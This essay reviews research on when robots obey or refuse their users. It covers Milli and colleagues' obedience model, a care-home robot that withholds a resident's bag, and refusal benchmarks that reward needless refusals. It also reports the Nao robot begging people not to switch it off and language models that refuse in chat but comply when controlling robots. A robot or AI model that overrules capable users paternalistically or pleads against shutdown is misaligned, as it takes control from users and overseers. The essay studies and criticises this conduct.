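*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) presents a mathematical model in which a person knows what she values and a robot does not. In each round she gives an order, and the robot either follows it or does something else. The robot learns about her values from her orders, but she sometimes orders the wrong thing. Her chance of ordering an action is proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the value of the action to her and β measures how error-prone she is. As β approaches 0, she always orders what is best for her, and as it grows, her orders become random.

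Suppose Emma can order tea or whisky, and tea is worth one point more to her. With β = 2, the value Milli and colleagues used in their simulations, she orders tea 62% of the time and whisky 38%. An obedient robot therefore brings the drink she values less on 38% of evenings. A robot that knew her values would bring tea every time, which would gain her an average of 0.38 points an evening.

Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot, which acts on its average estimate of the user's values given all her past orders, never does worse on average than an obedient one. It does better unless the user is perfectly rational, in which case it always obeys. The more error-prone she is, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, though it also learns more slowly because her orders are less informative. In the long run, it follows an order only if the ordered action is already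 the best one.

These proofs assume that the robot has a correct model of the person. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, a robot whose model left out features that mattered to the person obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. When the model included extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more and still did better than one that obeyed blindly.

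A missing feature is dangerous because the robot can mistake a deliberate order for an error, and the features that designers leave out may well be the personal ones. Emma, for example, may order the whisky on the anniversary of her husband's death because they used to drink it together. A robot whose list contains only taste, health and cost cannot explain her order, so it is likely to treat it as a mistake.

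One of the two safeguards Milli and colleagues offer is for the robot to use the maximum likelihood estimate of the person's values, meaning the values under which the person's orders so far would have been most probable. After a single order, this robot obeys as long as some possible values would make the order the best choice. Unlike the theoretically best robot, it also acts the same way if its designers have misjudged how error-prone the person is.

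The other safeguard is a trial period. The robot obeys for the first ten rounds and checks how often it would have obeyed anyway, based on its estimate from a single order. If it clearly would not have obeyed almost every time, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the uncorrected one when features were missing and equally well when they were not. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

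Even a robot with a perfect model can earn a higher reward without respecting the person it serves. The reward in each round depends on the situation, the robot's action and the person's values, but not on what she ordered. If Emma asks for whisky and gets tea, the reward is no lower because the robot overruled her, however much she minds. The robot uses her order only as evidence about her values, and once it has learned enough about them, it no longer needs her orders.

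In the two-drink example, if Emma ordered tea on 62 of a hundred evenings and whisky on the other 38, the robot would conclude that tea is better for her and bring it every night. But she may simply like variety, which the simplified model can't represent because it treats each round as independent of the last.

One could add a term to the model for the value of getting what one asked for, but somebody would have to decide how large it should be. It would be simpler to let the robot ask. The robot in the model can only act, but a real one could say "Did you mean tea?" and learn from her answer whether she had misspoken or had chosen whisky.

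The model sets no limit on how forcefully the robot can act toward her. The robot can take any available action that it estimates she would value more than the one she ordered, which could include taking the glass away.

### Mohammed's bag

In *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, a competition entry for a major robotics conference, Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023) also focus on how hard it is to guess what someone really wants. The team included Briggs, who had worked on the five checks. The entry uses "intelligent disobedience", an idea from guide dog training, in which dogs learn to disobey unsafe commands.

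Mohammed lives in a care home where smoking is forbidden. He has respiratory problems and depression, and he misses cigarettes. He asks a robot to help him relax and to fetch his bag from another room. The robot goes through five steps:

1. It starts from fixed global objectives, here the health and safety of the people in the home.
2. It identifies the local objective, which is that Mohammed wants to relax.
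3. It infers his plan. It offers him chewing gum that is already in the room, and when he insists on the bag, it concludes that he wants to smoke.
4. It checks the plan against the global objectives and finds a conflict, since smoking could worsen his breathing.
5. It looks for a way to resolve the conflict, known as mediation. It might apologise, explain that he may not smoke there, and suggest gum, meditation or a talk with a nurse.

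Mediation is more considerate than a flat refusal. Paster and colleagues recognise that refusing could also worsen Mohammed's depression, so they want the robot to word its answer with this in mind. A visitor who made the same request might hear only that smoking is not allowed.

Yet when Mohammed repeats his order after hearing an alternative, the robot takes this as proof that he is after cigarettes. People who repeat an order in that situation usually mean it, so a robot that respected his decisions would take the repetition as a reason to comply. The bag might also contain a phone, as Paster and colleagues admit, and the robot could easily have asked him what he wanted from it.

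The home's rule and Mohammed's health are also separate grounds for refusing. The rule applies to everyone and protects other residents from smoke and fire, but it forbids only smoking in the home, so Mohammed is still allowed to have the bag. He might want to take his cigarettes to a bench outside the gate. If he cannot fetch the bag himself, the robot, by refusing, keeps his property out of his reach because of something he might do with it.

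Paster and colleagues list respect for autonomy among the values at stake, but in discussing it they focus on the risk that an explicit refusal will embarrass Mohammed. They acknowledge a deeper weakness in the design, which assumes that he shares the goal of staying healthy, although he might prefer smoking if the choice were entirely his. The framework also lets designers decide when the robot should disobey. The moral avatar would at least have started from Mohammed's own ranking of health and pleasure.

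The strongest response in the entry is to ignore the instruction altogether. The team proposed testing the design in simulations and in a video game where one player acts as the resident and another as the robot, but the entry includes no results.

### Robots run by language models

In 2023, Paster and colleagues described inferring other people's plans as one of the biggest areas in which natural intelligence still surpassed AI. They suggested connecting their game to a language model, mainly to phrase the robot's explanations. In newer robots, a language model may also interpret the order, often using camera images, and plan the steps that other software carries out. Designers can give the model rules in ordinary English, and its training also influences what it refuses.

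A robot that uses a language model can converse much more easily. It could ask Mohammed what is in his bag and understand the answer. But it is harder to find out why the robot refused an order. An engineer can trace Nao's objection to a particular rule about edges. A language model can also give a reason, but the reason is more text from the same model and may not describe what caused the refusal. Someone who wants to know whether the clinic, the maker or the model's training kept Emma from her whisky could get a fluent but wrong answer.

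Designers therefore need to test what these robots do. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, includes situations where one person's request conflicts with other people's interests or with a rule. A robot fails if it simply carries out the request. To pass, it has to name the people affected or the rule, and propose a compromise, an order in which to do things, or a refusal. For example, if one person has asked for the scissors and another picks up the only pair, the robot should mention that somebody had already asked for them.

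The benchmark also tests whether a robot follows household rules that it received earlier. The robot must still do what the person asked without breaking the rule. This helps prevent needless refusals, because a robot cannot pass by citing the rule and doing nothing. The test is less helpful when the rule forbids what the user wants. If Emma asks for alcohol and her daughter has told the robot not to serve it, the robot cannot satisfy them both, and somebody has to decide whether the daughter had the authority to make the rule.

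*When Robots Say No* (2025) presents a benchmark for "empathic ethical disobedience", a term that suggests a robot should refuse considerately as well as correctly. Such a test needs harmless orders as well as hazardous ones, because a robot that refused everything would get a perfect score on the hazardous ones alone. Its designers also have to decide which orders count as hazardous. If a benchmark gave credit for refusing an alcoholic a beer, Slavkovik and colleagues' example, a robot could raise its safety score by overruling capable adults about what they drink.

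Even when a robot runs on a language model, the strongest thing it can do to its user still depends on which actions its maker allows. ElliQ, a companion robot for older people, can keep track of its user's medicines and notify a caregiver if she feels unwell. It cannot access or manage her financial data, even if she asks it to. This blanket limit probably protects some users from fraud, but a woman who can no longer read her bank statements will have to find someone else to help.

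## How a robot should refuse: reasons, alternatives and the user's override

The way a robot refuses an order affects how much control its user keeps, whatever rule led it to refuse. Emma has more control over her evening if the robot tells her who ruled out the whisky, offers her another way to get it, or lets her override the refusal.

### Giving reasons

Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a machine should never refuse an order without giving reasons. In their model, it puts the order through four checks:

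1. Feasibility: can it carry out the order?
2. Safety: would doing so endanger the user, the surroundings or the machine itself?
3. Norms: would it break a law, an ethical principle or a social convention?
4. Efficiency: does it have something more important to do, or is the task somebody else's job?

If the order passes, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it refuses and gives reasons that the user can dispute. If she overrides the refusal, the robot evaluates the order again. Briggs and Scheutz's five checks concern whether to accept an order, while this model also covers what the user can do about a refusal.

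The reasons a robot should give for refusing depend on which check the order failed. If the task is impossible, the robot should report what it tried and what happened. If the task is dangerous, it should provide a safety analysis. If the task breaks a norm, it should name the norm and explain why the norm exists. Slavkovik and colleagues want the robot to justify its decision as well as explain it, by showing why it could not have decided otherwise.

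Emma's robot would struggle to meet this standard. It can explain that the clinic has forbidden alcohol, but the clinic could have decided differently. The robot should at least tell her that the rule is the clinic's, so that she knows where to take her objections.

Checking every order would be slow, so Slavkovik and colleagues sketch three ways for a machine to choose which orders to question. It could use a fixed list, look for warning signs such as a low battery, or check orders at random and learn which tasks and users tend to cause problems. The last method is risky for Emma. If her evening orders often fail the checks, the robot might learn to question her when she asks for water. A fixed list is cruder, but Emma could read it to find out which orders the robot would question.

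### Which refusals the user may override

Machines make mistakes, so Slavkovik and colleagues think people should have the last word on some refusals:

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
| Danger to the surroundings, including other people | No |
| Danger to the machine | Only in an emergency |
| The order is unethical, antisocial or unlawful | Yes |
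| The task is inefficient | Only in an emergency |

To override a refusal, the user must show that she has the authority and accept liability for the result. If the robot refused on ethical, social or legal grounds, she must also discuss the norm behind the refusal with it in a structured dialogue. Slavkovik and colleagues treat danger to others differently from danger to the user because people nearby cannot consent to the risk or override the robot themselves.

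The paper is not quite consistent about danger to the user. In one passage, Slavkovik and colleagues deny the user any choice when obeying would directly cause serious harm to her or someone else. But in the table, the blind owner of the robot guide dog, one of their examples, can override its refusal to cross when a driver is running a red light. The owner does not know about the car, so the two positions are compatible if an override counts only when the user knows about the danger.

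Emma knows about the danger. Slavkovik and colleagues class a robot's refusal to bring an alcoholic a beer as normative, but the table would also let Emma override the refusal if the robot classed it as danger to the user. She hears the robot's reasons, repeats her order, accepts responsibility and gets her whisky. Mohammed's robot, by contrast, treated his repeated request for his bag as evidence against him.

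A clinic could still stop Emma from having the whisky without changing the table. It could give only a nurse the authority to override, leaving Emma with none. She should have that authority because the decision is hers, whoever owns the robot. The clinic could also argue that a drunk Emma might fall against a carer, and classify the whisky as a danger to the surroundings. The table also does not cover her capacity to decide, so it is unclear whether her acceptance of liability still counts after her sixth glass.

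Accepting liability adds little to Emma's burden, because she would suffer the main harm anyway. In effect, she agrees not to blame the clinic or the maker. Slavkovik and colleagues propose this transfer of liability as a design principle and do not base it on any country's law, so a court might not recognise it.

The table also gives a reasonable answer for the taxi passenger who wants an illegal U-turn to get to hospital. If the road is empty, the likely cost is a fine, which the passenger can pay. If a cyclist is coming, the turn also endangers the surroundings, so the order falls under both a "yes" and a "no" in the table. The stricter answer should apply because the cyclist has not agreed to the risk.

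The table gives the wrong result for phishing. The emails would not physically injure anyone, so the robot refuses only because they are unethical and unlawful, and the user can override both objections by accepting liability. This does not protect the recipients. A man who loses his savings can recover them only if he notices the fraud, traces the user, wins in court and the user still has the money. Accepting liability also won't deter a fraudster who expects never to be caught.

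The woman who cannot type has no ordinary way to send phishing emails, so a robot that sent them for her would be giving her the ability to defraud people. An ordinary computer also sends such emails when told to, but only for people who can already use one. Relying on liability instead of refusal would mainly deter people who expect to be held liable.

Slavkovik and colleagues' own argument about people nearby also applies to the strangers, who have not consented to the fraud and cannot override it. A better rule would let users override a refusal only if all the serious harm, physical or financial, would fall on themselves or on people who had agreed to it. Emma would get her whisky and the taxi would turn on an empty road, but the robot would not send the emails. Trivial harms to others should not count, because otherwise a user could not override her robot's refusal to tell a rude joke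 at dinner.

### When a refusal is too harsh

Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, studied how a robot should word a refusal. They drew on politeness theory, in which "face" is the public self-image that people want to protect, including their wish for approval and for freedom from imposition. Refusing an order on moral grounds threatens a person's face because it expresses disapproval of what she wants. They predicted that the best refusal would threaten face in proportion to how wrong the order was.

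Fifty-eight people in the United States watched videos in which the humanoid robot Pepper teaches two students to play Battleship. One student leaves to take a phone call, and the other asks Pepper either for a hint about how to win or to check whether there is money in the absent student's wallet. Pepper responds with a pointed question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"). Each participant saw all four combinations of request and response and rated them on scales from 0 to 100. On the harshness scale, 50 was ideal.

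The clearest result is that participants found the rebuke too harsh when the student had only asked for a hint. The Bayes factor, which measures how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than another, was about 89,000. Only this combination of request and response clearly made Pepper less likeable. There was weak evidence (a Bayes factor of 2.7) that the question was too mild a response to the wallet request, but asking it did not make Pepper less likeable. Jackson and colleagues conclude that it is better for a robot to err on the side of mildness.

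There is much weaker evidence that matching the response to the request is ideal. The Bayes factors were only 1.4 and 3.0 for the claim that the two matched combinations were appropriately harsh. Participants rated Pepper as both too polite and too direct before it had refused anything, which makes the ratings hard to interpret. They were also watching someone else make the request, so the study did not measure how it feels to be refused.

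Both requests in the videos were unfair to the absent student, whereas Emma's order wrongs nobody. If a rebuke should be proportional to the wrong, she should not get one. The milder wording would not suit her either. "Are you sure you should be drinking?" is a reproach phrased as a question, and a woman who has already decided to drink may find it more patronising than a plain "The clinic has told me not to bring alcohol."

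### When a rebuke becomes pressure

A rebuke can put pressure on the user even after the robot has refused. Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, propose a simple formula for choosing what a robot should say when someone breaks a norm. It adds the moral value of the response to its social value. The moral value is highest when the robot's words convey exactly how serious the violation is. The social value is negative:

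Social value = −Σ (importance of the observer × threat to face)

The sum covers everyone who hears the rebuke, including the person rebuked. If Emma cares equally about everyone's opinion, including her own, a rebuke in front of three guests is four times as bad for her as one in private. Wen and Williams think the real harm probably grows more slowly as the audience gets larger.

Wen and Williams also consider the benefits of threatening someone's face. Seeing the offender called out may comfort a victim, a harsh response may be more memorable, and some Confucian ethicists think shame helps people improve. But they warn that a robot that gave these benefits too much weight might look for opportunities to shame people in public, and they worry about robots "norm policing".

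The formula is hard to apply to Emma because it requires a true value for how serious the violation is. If the clinic enters a high value for drinking, the robot will scold her, and under the formula this will count as honesty. If drinking is her own business, the true value is zero and the robot has no violation to correct.

A rebuke becomes pressure, like Marie's tenth reminder to walk, when it works by being unpleasant rather than by telling the user something. One sign is that the robot waits until other people are present to scold the user. If it warns Emma that it will scold her in front of her sister the next time she asks for whisky, it is threatening her, though the threat is milder than withholding dinner. Another sign is that the robot keeps scolding her after she has heard its reason and answered it.

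Robots that run on language models may moralise by default. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classified the reasons the models gave for not complying. The models gave an ethical reason in 70% of non-compliant responses, no reason in 23%, their own rules in 6% and a lack of ability in 1%. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure was between 0 and 4%. Even for prompts about suicide and self-harm, about 40% of refusals presented the request as wrong.

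A clinic's robot is often more honest when it cites its rules than when it gives a moral reason for refusing. If it tells Emma that drinking is wrong, it hides that the clinic made the decision. Li and colleagues, however, suggest that a model avoids responsibility when it blames its rules. Their study did not measure how users reacted. Many of its prompts concerned serious crimes, so the same models might respond more gently to an order for whisky.

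A language model that gives a well-worded refusal in chat may still comply when it controls a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), language models refused 73% of harmful requests from a user in text, and 84% when the text described a robot. When the models controlled a simulated robot, they refused only 18% to 25%, depending on the method of control. Tests on a real robot gave similar results. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and GPT-6 Sol refused 76%, but neither refused in any of their 201 trials with the real robot. Designers therefore have to test refusals on the robot itself.

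### Offering an alternative

*When Robots Say No*, which introduced the benchmark for "empathic ethical disobedience", compares refusals that express concern with refusals that offer another solution. In its study, 54 people, mostly young adults in Ukraine, read ten stories in which someone gives a robot a clearly risky order. In one, a supervisor tells the robot to carry a crate that is too heavy for it. The robot either obeys, refuses empathically by saying it is worried that someone could get hurt, or refuses constructively: "I cannot lift this safely, but I can bring a dolly to move it."

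On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' average trust in the robot was 2.84 when it obeyed, 6.11 when it refused empathically and 6.20 when it refused constructively. They rated the constructive refusals safest and the empathic ones most empathic. But no story included a plain refusal, so the study did not test whether either style is better than simply saying no. Every order was also dangerous, and the study did not measure how people feel when a robot refuses something harmless or something risky only to themselves.

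This gap affects the benchmark itself, a simulation in which software learns when to refuse. At each step, the robot receives an order and an uncertain estimate of its risk. It can obey, refuse in one of four ways, ask for clarification or propose an alternative. The simulated user's trust then changes roughly as follows:

New trust = (1 − λ) × old trust + gain for a safe outcome − loss for an accident + gain for an explained refusal

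Here λ is the rate at which trust fades. The formula has no penalty for refusing a harmless order, so a robot can refuse needlessly and still gain trust by explaining itself.

The researchers first compared a learned policy with fixed rules. A robot that always obeyed caused harm on 70.2% of risky orders. Refusing whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed level reduced this to 25.8%, and two rules that also considered the user's mood or the ratings from the stories did about as well. The learned policy reduced it to 0.5%, but it refused 19.2 times per episode, compared with 10.6 for the simple risk rule. Only 78% of its refusals were justified, compared with 91% for the simple rule, so it refused needlessly about four times per episode rather than about once. Yet the simulated user's trust was 0.98 out of 1 with the learned policy and 0.26 with the simple rule.

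They then compared four versions of PPO, a common trial-and-error learning method. Each cell below gives the result with familiar types of user, then the result with unfamiliar users and disturbances such as noisier risk estimates.

| Version | Risky orders that led to harm | Refusals per episode | Simulated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.7% → 9.9% | 14.2 → 27.9 | 0.94 → 0.46 |
| With memory | 1.9% → 11.4% | 16.6 → 25.5 | 0.97 → 0.56 |
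| Unable to choose obedience when risk is high | 1.3% → 8.3% | 15.6 → 31.2 | 0.99 → 0.58 |
| Penalised for exceeding a limit on harm | 1.5% → 8.9% | 16.9 → 30.1 | 0.97 → 0.46 |

According to the paper's abstract, removing obedience from the robot's options "eliminates unsafe compliance", but some unsafe compliance remained in the results, even with familiar users. Under stress, every version refused far more often and still caused more harm. This combination is bad for a user whose habits differ from what the designers expected.

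The most useful result is that harm rose from 1.7% to 5.0% of risky orders when the basic version could no longer ask for clarification or offer alternatives. The F1 score, which combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of necessary refusals the robot made, fell from 0.81 to 0.46. Asking a question is often better than guessing, as the case of Mohammed's bag also suggests. But the effects of both actions were assumptions in the simulation, since no participant rated them.

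An alternative respects the user's decision only if it serves her purpose. A dolly serves the supervisor's purpose, which is to get the crate moved. Tea doesn't serve Emma's if she wants whisky because she likes it, but the robot could offer to phone a neighbour who would bring her a glass. The clinic's robot would then take no part in serving the drink, and Emma could still carry out her decision.

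### An override that people hesitate to use

Even a user who has an override may not use it. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all of them students, spend about ten minutes with the small robot Nao. An experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." Nao begged about half of them not to switch it off and said it was scared of the dark that would follow.

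Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left Nao on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. Among those who tried to switch it off, the plea increased the average hesitation from 4.7 to 10 seconds. Some who left it on said they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next or afraid of doing something wrong.

Switching off a robot is different from making it fetch a drink. The participants had no need to switch the robot off, but Emma wants her whisky, so she might be more determined than they were. She also has to live with the robot afterwards, and a plea could make her feel guilty every evening. A robot should therefore not plead with a user who overrides it. Slavkovik and colleagues' dialogue about norms carries a similar risk, because an override is of little use if the user has to win an argument first. The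 robot could give its reason once, ask her to confirm and then do as she says.

The switch was also hard to use. Of the 71 people who tried to turn Nao off, 35 needed more than one attempt, and eight of those needed four to seven. Eleven participants needed the experimenter's help. The participants were mostly healthy young adults, and the experimenter had shown them the button, so someone with stiff fingers or poor eyesight would probably find it harder.

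### What a stop button can do

Safety rules deal much more with stopping a machine than with making it obey. ISO 13482, the international safety standard for service robots in personal and commercial use, takes into account physical contact between robots and people. A second edition is awaiting approval and will replace the 2014 edition.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires a machine to have a control that brings it safely to a complete stop and takes priority over the controls that start it. Most machines also need an emergency stop that is easy to see, quick to reach and works in every operating mode. The exceptions are hand-held or hand-guided machines and those for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine, only allow someone to restart it.

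The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices* explains that the older Machinery Directive also requires emergency stops on most machinery. The new rules may not cover every robot in a home, because the regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use, according to iTeh Standards.

A stop control can protect a user from force, but it cannot make a robot carry out an order it has refused. If Emma presses the button, the robot stops and she still gets no whisky. She also loses its help with dinner and getting to the bathroom until somebody restarts it, so she can hardly use the button to protest. Remote supervision would not help her either, because the regulation allows a remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine only to start it, stop it or move it to a safe position.

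Stopping a robot may not be enough to end its use of force. If it is holding a man's wrist when its motors stop, its fingers may stay closed. The regulation requires an emergency stop to trigger protective movements where necessary, which for this robot should include opening its hand. The man also has to be able to reach the emergency stop button, so a single button on the robot's back would be a poor design.

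An override would therefore have to be a separate control, and the regulation limits what it could do. It prohibits operators from changing a machine's settings or rules if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. Under this rule, a maker could probably let Emma cancel a ban on carrying whisky, since a robot can carry whisky as safely as water. Letting her raise the limit on how hard the robot can grip her arm would probably be prohibited, even if she accepted liability for any bruises.
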